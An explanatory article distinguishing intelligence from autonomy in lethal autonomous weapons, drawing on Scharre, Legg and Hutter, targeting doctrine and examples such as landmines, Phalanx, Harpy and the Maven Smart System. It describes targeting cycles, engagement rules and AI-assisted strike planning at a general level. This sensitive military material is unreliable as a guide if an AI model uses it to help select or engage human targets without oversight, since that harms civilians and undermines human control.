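# Intelligence and Autonomy in Lethal Autonomous Weapons: How They Differ and How They Relate

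## What is a lethal autonomous weapon, and why is it often confused with an intelligent one?

A lethal autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Diplomats have discussed such weapons at the United Nations since 2014, several armed forces already own some, and campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots". Autonomy is how much a machine does without people. It is a poor guide to how intelligent the machine is, although public debate often treats the two as one property.

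Intelligence is, roughly, the capacity to choose actions that achieve a given goal, and autonomy is the freedom to carry out a task without a person's approval or supervision. An anti-personnel landmine has plenty of autonomy but almost no intelligence. It explodes when enough weight presses on it, without anyone approving the explosion or watching for it, and it cannot distinguish a soldier from a farmer. A good chess program is intelligent enough to beat any human player, but it has almost no autonomy when a player uses it for study, because it only suggests moves that the player is free to ignore. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, told diplomats in its *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015): "An autonomous weapon need not be very intelligent."

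### The parts of a weapon and the steps of an attack

In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) define a weapon system to include the munition, the platform that launches it, the sensor, the targeting process and any communication links, which may sit on several different vehicles. For most purposes, three parts are enough: a sensor that detects something in the surroundings, a decision element that determines whether to attack, and a munition that does the damage. In a landmine, these are a pressure plate, a trigger mechanism and an explosive charge. In a remotely piloted drone, they are a camera, a person at a distant control station and a missile. The decision element can be a spring, a computer or a person, and a weapon's autonomy depends on whether a person is part of the decision element.

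Armed forces break an attack into steps, which makes it easier to see where that person might be involved. The American targeting manual *JP 3-60* (2018) lists six.

| Step | What happens | Selecting or engaging? |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Sensors detect something that might be a target | Prepares the selection |
| Fix | Sensors confirm what it is and exactly where it is | Prepares the selection |
| Track | Sensors follow its movements | Prepares the selection |
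| Target | Staff check it against the law and their orders, estimate the harm to civilians, choose a means of attack and decide to attack | Selecting |
| Engage | The order goes out and the weapon strikes | Engaging |
| Assess | Observers make a first estimate of the damage | Neither |

Most definitions of autonomous weapons rest on two functions, selecting a target and engaging it. Selecting means picking the particular person or object to attack, and engaging means using force against it. A cruise missile flies to its destination by itself, but a person chose the destination, so the missile engages a target it did not select.

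The manual's sequence is meant for staffs and headquarters, but a machine can compress it. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that has defended American warships since 1980, searches, evaluates threats, tracks, fires and checks for a kill with no operator input during the engagement. A landmine compresses the sequence further, because it finds, fixes and selects its victim at the moment of a single footstep, and nobody has to assess the result.

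Selection is also too complicated to capture in a single row of a table. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026), an international lawyer, describes it as the gradual narrowing of a pool of candidates. Suppose an operator tells a weapon to look for a certain type of armoured vehicle, and the weapon finds one and attacks it. The operator chose the type of vehicle, and the weapon chose which one to attack. If "selecting" covers both choices, then even an autonomous weapon shares the work with a person. If it covers only the weapon's choice, the definition leaves out the operator's contribution. Sari prefers to ask how the operator and the system divide the work.

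### In, on and out of the loop

The usual shorthand for that division is the human's position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a machine senses, decides and acts.

With a human in the loop, the machine does part of a task, then waits for a person to act. For example, a phone may download an update but need the user's approval to install it. With a human on the loop, the machine continues without waiting for approval, while a person watches and can stop it. Cruise control holds a car's speed, for example, but the driver can brake if that speed no longer suits the road. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene once the machine is running. An airbag, for example, inflates too quickly for the driver to stop it.

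Human operators "on the loop" supervise an automatic defence system and can shut it down if it malfunctions. However, Scharre warns in *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force* that they may learn of the malfunction only when the system attacks something it should not have.

The labels also make sense only in relation to a specific task. A self-driving car steers and changes lanes without help, but its passenger still decides where to go. The labels don't indicate how dangerous a machine is, either. As Scharre observes, a toaster and a landmine are both simple switches with the human out of the loop, but the landmine is far more dangerous because of what happens when its switch closes.

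### Artificial intelligence, the law of war and the UN talks

Artificial intelligence is a loose term for computer systems that do things people need intelligence for, such as recognising faces, planning routes or holding a conversation. It covers both Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997 and could do nothing else, and present-day systems that write, program and reason across many subjects. Most recent progress has come from machine learning. Engineers supply many examples, such as photographs labelled "tank" or "lorry", and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a program until its answers match the labels. The program can then sort new photographs. Machine learning copes with messier scenes than hand-written rules can, and Sari expects it to spread autonomous targeting to more kinds of target and terrain. It also makes a program's behaviour harder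 to predict, because nobody wrote the rules the program follows and it may make mistakes on scenes unlike its training examples.

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, binds the people who use a weapon, however intelligent the weapon is. Under the rule of distinction, they may attack combatants and military objectives but not civilians who take no part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The duty to take precautions requires, among other things, that those who plan or decide on an attack do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful. They must verify the target before judging proportionality, because there is nothing to weigh until they know that the target is military. An operator who picks a particular vehicle can verify it before launch,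 but one who sends a weapon to look for vehicles of that type cannot yet know which one it will hit. The International Committee of the Red Cross suggests that the operator must still finish the verification before launch. Sari thinks this is impossible because the duty concerns the actual person or object under attack, and he concludes that part of the duty still has to be fulfilled after activation.

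The main forum for these questions is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that restricts arms such as those with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. Informal meetings on autonomous weapons began there in 2014, and a Group of Governmental Experts, made up of delegates from member states, took over the work in 2017. The CCW's 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the members extended the discussions to 2028 in November 2026 without committing to binding rules.

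### One word with several meanings

Scharre, who had earlier helped shape the Pentagon's policy on these weapons, found the first CCW meeting serious and thoughtful, but with "a strong sense of confusion" about what the participants were discussing. Much of that confusion comes from the word "autonomous."

"Autonomous" can mean independent of people. A robot vacuum cleaner that does the floors while its owner is out is autonomous in this sense, and so is a landmine. The word can also mean sophisticated. *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* (Scharre, 2015) sets out the scale that many writers have in mind: tripwires, toasters and mines are "automatic", rule-following machines such as programmable thermostats are "automated", and machines that learn or behave in ways not apparent from their code are "autonomous". Someone using this scale will deny that a landmine is autonomous, while someone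 who means independence will call it one of the most autonomous weapons ever made. They may think they disagree even though both can be right. Two people who use the scale may also place the same machine differently, because it has no agreed boundaries.

Philosophers use "autonomy" in an older and more demanding sense. For Kant, autonomy is self-legislation, in which a moral agent acts on principles it has laid down for itself. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes this "strong autonomy", which includes setting one's own goals and values, from the "weak autonomy" of engineering, in which a machine finds the means to a goal that someone else has set. A missile that circles over enemy territory looking for radars has weak autonomy at most, because people decided that it should look for radars. Scharre thinks free will is of little use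 as a test, since philosophers still dispute whether humans have it. In their definitions, he and Horowitz use the word "decision" only where a person makes one.

Films add to the confusion. Conn (2016) remarks in *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* that the phrase "autonomous weapon" makes the general public think of the Terminator. That character hunts without any human's permission, outwits its prey, and serves a computer network that has turned against its makers. Because it combines independence, cleverness and self-chosen purposes, audiences have no reason to separate them. CNAS told the diplomats that the first autonomous weapons would more likely be missiles that loiter over an area, adaptive cyber weapons, or undersea vehicles that hunt submarines, partly because so few civilians are present under the sea or in cyberspace.

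Hollywood is only partly to blame for the confusion between intelligence and autonomy, because some tasks do require intelligence to perform without human help. A mine needs no intelligence to detonate when someone steps on it, but a machine needs a great deal to find one armed man in a crowded street unaided. People who worry about such machines have some reason to think of intelligence and autonomy together, though it is a mistake to assume that one always comes with the other.

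The Pentagon's definition of a fully autonomous weapon separates autonomy from intelligence. According to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an article in the online law and security journal Just Security, such a weapon is "able and authorized" to select and engage targets without human intervention. Engineers supply the ability, which can be very modest if the target is easy enough. Authorisation comes from whoever sets the weapon's limits, however skilled the engineering.

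### What depends on the difference

The definition of "autonomous" determines which weapons a rule would cover. In 2017 the British defence ministry reserved the term for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and stated that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, object that such a strict definition fits almost nothing and appears to serve a political aim. A ban based on it would not cover a weapon that finds and attacks targets on its own but cannot understand intent.

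The more common definition is based on independence and requires only that a weapon can select and engage targets by itself. Lundgren and Wood point out that this includes missile interceptors that have been in service for decades, and even landmines. Scharre and Horowitz think any definition that includes large numbers of existing weapons is almost certainly mistaken. They would exclude ordinary mines because they are simple and predictable, and stay where someone put them. Those are good reasons to regulate mines separately, as governments already do, but no person decides when a mine explodes.

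Sari distinguishes a program that recommends targets to a commander from a weapon, however capable the program is, because it applies no force itself. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, from another Washington think tank, argues that the definition should cover any program that can select targets and direct other machines to strike them without an operator. Both positions depend on whether a person still comes between the program's output and the strike, not on how good the output is.

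Confusing autonomy with intelligence also obscures which objections to these weapons better AI could answer. CNAS urged the diplomats to separate worries about whether autonomous weapons could obey the law of war from worries that would persist even if they did. Better recognition would at least partly address the worry that a weapon will mistake an ambulance for a troop carrier, but not the objection that a human being ought to make the decision to kill. CNAS took its example of a lasting worry from finance. On 6 May 2010, the American stock market lost nearly a tenth of its value within minutes, after an automated sale set off high-frequency trading programs faster than anyone could step in. Rival autonomous weapons might set each other off in the same way, in what CNAS called a "flash war". That danger would remain even if every weapon identified its targets correctly, because it comes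 from the speed of the exchange and from each side's inability to examine the other's software.

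## What do intelligence and autonomy mean for a machine?

Distinguishing intelligence from autonomy requires a definition of each that excludes the other. Computer scientists have a well-known definition of intelligence that doesn't mention supervision, and many engineers define autonomy without mentioning intelligence. Some control engineers disagree and include competence in their definition of autonomy.

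### Intelligence as success in choosing actions

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, drew on what experts' definitions of human intelligence have in common to define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent here is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is whatever responds to them. Under this definition, a machine counts as intelligent because of what its choices achieve, and reasoning, learning and planning matter only as means to that end.

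In their model, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number showing how well things are going. The agent then takes an action, and the cycle repeats. In their example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins land, and keeps both coins if the guess is correct. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the dollar is the reward. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. An intelligent player who noticed that the coins were biased would change the guess.

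Legg and Hutter then turn the definition into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\pi$ | The agent: a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and picks the next action |
| $\mu$ | One environment |
| $E$ | All the environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
| $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ | The total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment |
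| $K(\mu)$ | The environment's complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it |
| $2^{-K(\mu)}$ | The environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity |
| $\Upsilon(\pi)$ | The agent's intelligence: its expected rewards, each multiplied by its weight, added up over all the environments |

Suppose there were only two environments, a simple one that takes 2 bits to describe and has a weight of 1/4, and a more complex one that takes 5 bits and has a weight of 1/32. A specialist with an expected reward of 0.9 in the complex environment and nothing in the simple one scores 0.9/32, or about 0.03. A generalist with an expected reward of 0.5 in the simple environment and only 0.1 in the complex one scores about 0.13. Deep Blue scores badly for the same reason. Chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, so playing it superbly adds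 little to the score, and Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a crude program that just repeats whatever has earned it rewards before.

The extra weight on simple environments comes from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 to follow. A complicated polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. An intelligent person tries the simple rule first, and the weighting gives higher scores to agents that do the same.

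The measure uses expected reward because an agent can succeed by luck. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks "yes or no?" about each. Answering "yes" wins the note every time until the 13th round, when the questioner will shoot anyone who says "yes". A player who has noticed the pattern says "yes" and dies, while a less intelligent player who missed it might say "no" and survive. "Yes" was still the intelligent answer, given what the player knew. By the same reasoning, a weapon that hits the right vehicle by accident has not shown intelligence.

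No program can compute $K$ exactly, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the formula as purely theoretical and unsuitable for scoring real agents directly. The weights also depend on the basic computer assumed when measuring program length. Legg and Hutter expected that choice to make little difference, but *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls it highly nontrivial.

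The full measure is also too broad for weapons. A guided missile would score close to zero, as Deep Blue does, because it does only one thing. But *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) defines the sum over any chosen class of environments, and *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* allows any non-negative weights. For a weapon, the sensible class is the surroundings it might have to fight in, such as open sea, desert or a crowded street. One weapon is then more intelligent than another if it chooses better actions across more of them.

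The formula has no term for a person who must approve the agent's actions. A supervisor who checks them is part of the environment and affects what happens after the agent has chosen. Removing the supervisor puts the agent in a different environment, where it may collect more or less reward. But $\Upsilon$ already adds up the agent's results over every environment, so the score stays the same.

### Autonomy as freedom to act

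In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) cite Isaiah Berlin's distinction between negative freedom, the absence of external constraints, and positive freedom, the capacity to pursue one's goals without help. Someone who cannot swim has the negative freedom to cross an unguarded river but lacks the positive freedom to do so.

Autonomy, in the sense of acting without approval or supervision, is a negative freedom. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, finds that writers on autonomous weapons generally use the word in this sense, to mean that a weapon can operate "free from human influence and involvement".

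*On a Functional Definition of Intelligence* (Sritriratanarak and Garcia, 2023) distinguishes autonomy from intelligence. It defines a system as autonomous if it can carry out actions "without external supervision or approval", and notes that many such systems have no intelligence. It also describes the opposite case, a control system that works out the right setting for a machine but can only recommend it. That system has a goal and decides how to reach it, but it has no autonomy because someone else has to apply the setting.

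Scharre makes a similar distinction between kinds of missile in *Army of None* (2018), his book on autonomous weapons. A homing missile has rudimentary intelligence, because it can sense a moving target and "determine the right course of action", in this case which way to turn. But its designers tightly constrain its autonomy, and it pursues only the target that a person chose. Scharre compares it to an attack dog that police send after one suspect, as opposed to a wild dog that picks its own victims, although the two dogs may be equally clever.

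He also says that GPS-guided missiles have "very little autonomy", although many cannot be called back after launch. They cannot choose a target or even a route. Whether anyone can still stop a weapon is therefore not enough to determine how autonomous it is. At least four things matter: which tasks people have handed over to it, how closely they supervise it, how long it may run, and over what area.

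A GPS-guided missile performs one small task, staying on course to a fixed point, without supervision and usually for minutes or hours. A landmine selects and attacks its victim without supervision, possibly for decades, but only on a patch of ground about the size of a boot. Fitting the mine with a timer that disarms it after a week would greatly reduce its autonomy without changing its intelligence.

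These parts of autonomy do not add up to a single number. One underwater vehicle might be allowed to hunt submarines across a whole sea for a day, and another inside one harbour for a month. The first has more autonomy in area and the second has more in duration, but there is no general answer to which is more autonomous.

### One program under three settings

Suppose a warship's radar shows 40 contacts, and a program ranks them by how likely it estimates each is to be a missile heading for the ship. Four of the contacts are missiles. All four are in the program's top five, but a helicopter is third. The program classifies those five as targets and the other 35 as harmless. The crew can run the program under three permission settings.

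| Setting | What the program may do without approval | What happens to the helicopter |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend only | Display the ranking, but fire at nothing | It is safe unless an officer approves the shot |
| Act unless vetoed | Fire at its chosen contacts after a ten-second warning | It is safe only if an officer cancels the shot in time |
| Act freely | Fire at its chosen contacts immediately | The ship fires on it |

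The program's skill is the same in every row. It finds all four missiles and makes the same mistake about the helicopter. The setting changes only what the program may do without approval, from firing no shots to firing at any contact it classifies as a threat.

The crew could also leave the setting alone and install a better program that correctly moves the helicopter down to 30th place. Under "recommend only", the new program would choose better than the old one but still could not fire.

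The outcome depends on both intelligence and autonomy. With the setting on "recommend only", a missile might arrive while the officer is still reading the list, and a tired officer might approve the shot at the helicopter anyway. Changing the setting can therefore greatly affect the safety of the ship and the helicopter, even though the ranking stays the same.

The example assumes that the program does not learn during use. If it learned from the results of its own shots, a copy with permission to fire would have different data to learn from than a copy that only gave advice, and their skills might come to differ. Their autonomy would then have affected their intelligence, but an engineer could still measure each copy's ranking skill separately from its permissions.

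Sritriratanarak and Garcia would object that ranking contacts is only a skill, because they reserve "intelligence" for a combination of learning, knowledge and reasoning. They point out that a lookup table can perform a small enough task perfectly. But the permission settings would work the same way even if the ranking came from a system that could also learn chess and write poetry.

### Is intelligence a part of autonomy?

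Scharre and Horowitz divide the usual meanings of autonomy into three dimensions: the human-machine relationship (in, on or out of the loop), the machine's complexity, and the task it performs. They argue that these dimensions are independent, so a machine with more sophisticated reasoning does not necessarily control more tasks. Their example is a thermostat, which heats an empty house without supervision but can do very little else.

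"Independent" here means that a designer can change one dimension without changing the others. The dimensions can still be correlated, as height and weight are, and some combinations are more common or more sensible than others. For example, machines that do difficult tasks unsupervised tend to be complex, because simple ones would fail.

In *Army of None*, Scharre gives the same three dimensions but writes that "intelligence is the third dimension of autonomy", and that a machine can become more autonomous along any of them. By that usage, the better radar program is more autonomous than the old one, even though it still cannot fire. If autonomy means freedom from supervision, the better program is only more intelligent.

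This disagreement is only about the meaning of "autonomy". Scharre still regards the dimensions as independent, and someone who uses the word more narrowly would agree with him about what each machine does, how well it does it and who can stop it. But the definition matters when someone writes a rule. A treaty that limited autonomy in the broad sense could forbid the upgrade that saves the helicopter, which would be allowed if the treaty limited only the freedom to fire without approval.

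Scharre puts intelligence under the same heading because users find sophisticated machines harder to predict. He learned this from a thermostat that adapts to its owner's habits. The night before he came home from a holiday, he set it online to 70°F (21°C), but he arrived to find the house at 84°F (29°C). Its motion sensor had detected nobody at home, so it had gone back to its energy-saving setting. He was allowed to control the thermostat the whole time, but he did not understand it well enough to do so properly. Added intelligence can therefore weaken supervision even when nobody has agreed to supervise less. This causal link between two properties is easier to describe if each has its own name.

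### The case for building competence into autonomy

Some control engineers define autonomy in terms of ability. *Control and Machine Intelligence for System Autonomy* (Antsaklis and Rahnama, 2018) defines it as a system's ability to attain a set of goals under a set of uncertainties. On this view, an autopilot that can adjust when ice forms on the wings is more autonomous than one that works only in normal conditions, because it copes with more uncertainty. Autonomy in this sense is Berlin's positive freedom, and the definition is very close to Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, with "uncertainties" in place of "a wide range of environments".

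An appendix to the paper reproduces the findings of a task force on "intelligent control" that a society of control engineers set up in 1993. The task force considered a system highly autonomous if it could act appropriately in an uncertain environment for long periods without outside intervention. It concluded that high autonomy requires intelligence, while low autonomy requires little or none.

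This definition suits the machines these engineers had in mind. In 1987, Antsaklis had worked on a study of control systems for future space vehicles for NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. A distant probe cannot wait hours for a radio reply when something goes wrong, so its designers need to know whether it can cope alone and have little reason to ask whether it has permission to act alone. War on the Rocks' *Secret Agent Man* makes a related point about ordinary software. A program with no intelligence can easily run without human intervention, and what matters is "whether our goals will be accomplished" if people let it.

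Competence also affects how much people can delegate. A passenger who tells a self-driving car to go to the station leaves hundreds of smaller decisions to it, such as when to brake. A less capable car would need an instruction for each one. People can therefore give a more intelligent machine broader tasks, which involve more actions that nobody approves individually. The passenger still decides whether to delegate the trip.

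The definition gives odd results for weapons, however. It rates a landmine's autonomy as low, even though no person approves the explosion. If the mine's goal is to explode under any sufficient weight, it does so reliably but faces almost no uncertainty, and if its goal is to kill soldiers and spare farmers, it fails. An unsupervised weapon whose sensors stopped working in fog would also count as less autonomous, even though it would have become more dangerous.

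Engineers who want to know whether a probe can survive alone can reasonably use "autonomy" to mean both operating without human control and doing so successfully. The negative sense, which means only the absence of human control, is better for deciding who must approve an attack, because a weapon that acts without human control still does so when it performs badly.

### Why numbered levels mix the two

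Engineers have often tried to rate autonomy on a numbered scale. The best known, published by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank in 1978, has ten levels. Near the bottom, the computer offers a person some options, and a little higher, it suggests one. Around the middle, it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, or unless the person stops it in time. At the top, it does the whole job and decides whether to tell anyone.

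A computer needs some intelligence to go from offering options to suggesting one, because it must judge which is best. To go from suggesting an action to carrying it out, it needs only permission and a connection to the controls. The radar program moves up several levels on this scale when the crew changes its setting, although its ranking is no better. A program that ranks much better but is only allowed to recommend stays at a low level. Even a landmine belongs near the top, so a high level is little evidence of how well a machine chooses.

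The levels used for cars have the same problem. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's summary of the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale, a Level 3 car does all the driving in certain conditions while a driver stays ready to take over. A Level 4 car needs no such driver in the conditions it is built for, and a Level 5 car needs none in any conditions. Moving from Level 3 to Level 4 therefore removes a supervisor, while moving from Level 4 to Level 5 requires the car to handle more conditions, such as snowstorms and unmapped roads.

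The Pentagon had paid for many studies of levels of autonomy by 2012, when the Defense Science Board, one of its own advisory committees, recommended abandoning the levels. The board's report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, called them counter-productive because they drew designers' attention to the computer and away from how it works with its operator. The board also complained that the levels wrongly implied "discrete levels of intelligence" and suggested that a vehicle could stay at one level for an entire mission. In practice, a drone might be at several levels at once, landing itself and planning its own route while its crew controls the camera and the weapons.

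The board proposed that designers explicitly assign each mental task in a mission to a person or a computer, instead of using levels. They would do this for everyone involved, from the vehicle's operator to the mission commander, and for each phase of the mission, since the best division of labour may change between phases. They would also state the trade-offs. For example, a system that gives more precise results in familiar situations may be more likely to fail in unfamiliar ones.

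The board thought the armed forces were making too little use of autonomy, partly because some military leaders associated the word with computers out of control. To reassure them, it stated that people supervise all autonomous systems "at some level". That is true only if setting a machine's limits in advance counts as supervision, and by that standard someone who buries a mine is supervising it.

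Numbered levels are still used despite the board's criticism. Some newer ones avoid the confusion better. For example, Feng and colleagues define five levels by the user's role rather than the machine's ability.

### Separate scales for separate properties

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel profile an AI system on four separate scales, each from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction or control. Efficacy is how much the system can affect its environment, with higher scores for environments where the effects matter more. Goal complexity is higher for systems that can break a large goal into smaller ones and balance them against each other. Generality is the range of tasks the system can handle. They applied the scales to four systems, and newer ones have since overtaken all four.

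| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a chatbot that can operate a computer | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The car has the most autonomy of the four but less generality than either chatbot. AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same autonomy score, although AlphaGo can only play Go and Claude can write, program and browse the web. A single scale of autonomy would have hidden these differences.

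The profile also suits the radar program, but changing its setting from "recommend only" to "act freely" would raise its efficacy as well as its autonomy. The other two scales, goal complexity and generality, would stay the same. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel draw a similar contrast under efficacy between a financial program that recommends trades and one that executes them. In their scheme, a program that affects the world only through people's decisions has less efficacy than one that acts directly.

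Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale also partly mixes competence with autonomy. They adapted it from the one for cars and define its levels by what a system "can" do independently, which might refer to its skill or its permissions. None of the four scales directly measures how well a system does its job. AlphaGo beat the world's best Go players, but a mediocre Go program running under the same arrangements would have much the same profile. A full description of the radar program would also need a score for the accuracy of its ranking.

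More recent work also treats autonomy as one property among several. Lassiter and Bent's survey, *Defining AI Agents* (2026), assesses autonomy, which they describe as the capacity to operate without external guidance, separately from learning, goal-directed behaviour and two other properties. They found that researchers still have no standard definition of an AI agent. They think the lack of agreed terms affects users as well as researchers, and cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which some people using AI agents misunderstood when they needed to take over.

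## Which weapons are simple but autonomous, and which are capable but supervised?

If intelligence and autonomy are separate properties, real systems should exist with all four combinations of high and low. Examples of three are easy to find. The table rates autonomy only in selecting and engaging targets.

| | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **Low intelligence** | Homing torpedoes and missiles; sentry guns in a mode that waits for approval | Landmines; the Phalanx ship-defence gun in automatic mode; the Harpy anti-radar munition |
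| **High intelligence** | The Maven Smart System, with its general-purpose AI models | Few well-documented cases; the Brimstone missile is an early and modest one |

"High" and "low" are relative, and a crew can move some weapons from one column to the other by changing a setting. The right-hand column also has more weapons in it than the phrase "killer robot" suggests. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) identified 154 military systems with some ability to find targets automatically. Of these, 49 could also attack without an operator's direct involvement, and most of those 49 protected ships, bases or vehicles from incoming missiles and shells. Another 50 only helped an operator decide. The rest were mostly unarmed, or public sources did not show whether they could attack alone.

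### Simple weapons that need no approval

| | Landmine | Phalanx in automatic mode | Harpy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it senses | Pressure | Radar echoes from approaching objects | Signals from enemy radars |
| Its rule | Explode under enough weight | Fire at anything on course to hit the ship within set speed limits | Dive into a radar whose signal meets its criteria |
| Where and how long it runs | One spot, possibly for decades | Close around the ship, while the crew leaves the mode on | A chosen area, for a few hours |
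| Who can stop it | Nobody, short of clearing the mine | The ship's crew | Nobody after launch |

The person who lays a mine knows where it is but not who will set it off. Scharre and Horowitz treat knowing the location as a form of control, and add that it depends on accurate records and on holding the territory. An army that loses its maps or retreats loses that control, but the mine still works.

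Phalanx has a more elaborate rule. Its computer checks whether a radar contact is coming closer, whether its predicted path would hit the ship, and how fast it is moving. The crew can adjust the minimum and maximum speeds. If these were 150 and 1,000 metres per second, the gun would ignore an airliner passing to one side, because its path misses the ship, and a helicopter approaching at 60 metres per second, because it is too slow. It would fire at a missile arriving at 300 metres per second, and at a friendly jet on the same course at the same speed, because short-range guns like this rarely have the electronic equipment that larger air defences use to recognise friendly aircraft.

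Armed forces accept such a crude rule because people are too slow to approve each shot. Britain's Rapier air-defence system launches a missile six seconds after detecting a target, and some systems that protect tanks from rockets react in less than a thousandth of a second. A Phalanx crew may therefore be able to stop the gun only after its first mistaken shot. Scharre and Horowitz stress that the crew is on the same ship as the gun and can disable it by hand even if its software fails or an enemy hacks it.

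The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. It flies to an area its operators chose in advance, switches on a sensor that detects radar signals, then attacks, on its own, a radar that fits its instructions. The operators know what kind of target it will hit, but not which one. The Harpy cannot tell whether civilians are nearby, and Boulanin and Verbruggen found no existing target-recognition system that could.

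Fully autonomous loitering munitions were still rare in 2017. Boulanin and Verbruggen found four in service, all Israeli, and the three newer ones also had a mode that kept a person involved. Britain, Germany and the United States had started and cancelled similar projects, partly because of controversy over letting a weapon choose targets. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to own a weapon it could not control at all times.

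### Why "cannot be recalled" differs from "chooses its own target"

A homing weapon can also be beyond anyone's control after launch and still have low autonomy. One of the first was the Wren, a German torpedo of the Second World War. A submarine's crew found an enemy ship and fired at it. The torpedo ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on two underwater microphones and steered towards the noise of the ship's propeller. The crew could not call it back, but they had already decided which ship to attack, and the microphones only corrected their aim.

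For most of history, people have been unable to recall a weapon after releasing it. An archer cannot stop an arrow in flight, but an arrow does not select its target. Phalanx does select its own targets, but its crew can shut it down at any moment.

The Harpy has more autonomy than the American HARM missile because it has more time and a larger area in which to find a target. Both weapons home in on radar signals. According to Scharre and Horowitz, the HARM has a maximum range of 90 kilometres and flies at over 1,200 kilometres an hour, so it stays in the air for about four and a half minutes. The Harpy can cover 500 kilometres at no more than 185 kilometres an hour, which gives it at least 2.7 hours, about 36 times as long. A pilot has to fire a HARM at a particular radar because the missile has no time to search for one, while the Harpy can keep flying until a radar appears. The Harpy's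 sensor and software need not be any better than the HARM's.

The same applies under water. Some sea mines contain a homing torpedo in a capsule that opens when a ship passes, and the torpedo then goes after the ship. Such a torpedo could work exactly as the Wren did, but no person has picked the ship.

Critics of this distinction argue that some homing missiles do select their targets. A pilot may fire at an aircraft too distant for the missile's sensor to detect. The missile then flies to a point in the sky, switches on its sensor and locks on to whatever matches its target description. Scharre and Horowitz reply that pilots time and aim the shot so that only the intended aircraft will be in the sensor's view. Whether the missile selects its target therefore depends on how people use it as well as on how engineers built it. If a pilot fired it towards a crowded patch of sky and left it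 to hit any matching aircraft, the missile would be selecting the target.

### Capable software that waits for people

The Maven Smart System is a decision-support system, meaning software that analyses data or proposes targets but leaves the decision to a person. Palantir, a data-analysis company, builds it for the Pentagon. American forces relied on it in Operation Epic Fury, the air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026.

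CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how an attack moves through the software. Maven combines drone video, satellite images, radar data and other intelligence on one map. In 2024, the American command responsible for the Middle East fed it data from 179 sources. Image-recognition programs draw yellow boxes around possible targets in live video, and analysts check the labels. A user selects a detected object, and Maven ranks the forces that could strike it, taking account of distance, fuel and time needed. The user picks a force, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

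General-purpose language models, the technology behind chatbots, extend Maven by letting officers ask questions about its data in ordinary language. The models can also look for patterns across thousands of detections and propose courses of action. Commanders can request lists of a particular type of target, such as missile batteries or senior commanders, ranked by strategic importance (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). After an attack, the system can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. The Harpy has none of these abilities, but it can start an attack without human approval.

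Maven's language model was Anthropic's Claude until 2026. Anthropic insisted on contract terms barring its use for fully autonomous lethal weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon demanded the right to use it for all lawful purposes. They disagreed about what the model would be permitted to do, not how capable it was. The Pentagon then moved to other suppliers. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's technology chief said Maven's users preferred newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. A different model can thus change how well or how quickly Maven works without changing who may order a strike.

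Officials and Palantir have published striking figures about Maven's speed.

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| In exercises in 2023–24, about 20 people matched a targeting team from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000 | An assessment that CSIS quotes |
| American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before Maven | CSIS |
| They struck 13,000 targets in 38 days | The Pentagon's chief AI officer |
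| Planning 1,000 strikes for a single day takes one person four hours, where 50 people once needed two weeks | Palantir's technology chief |

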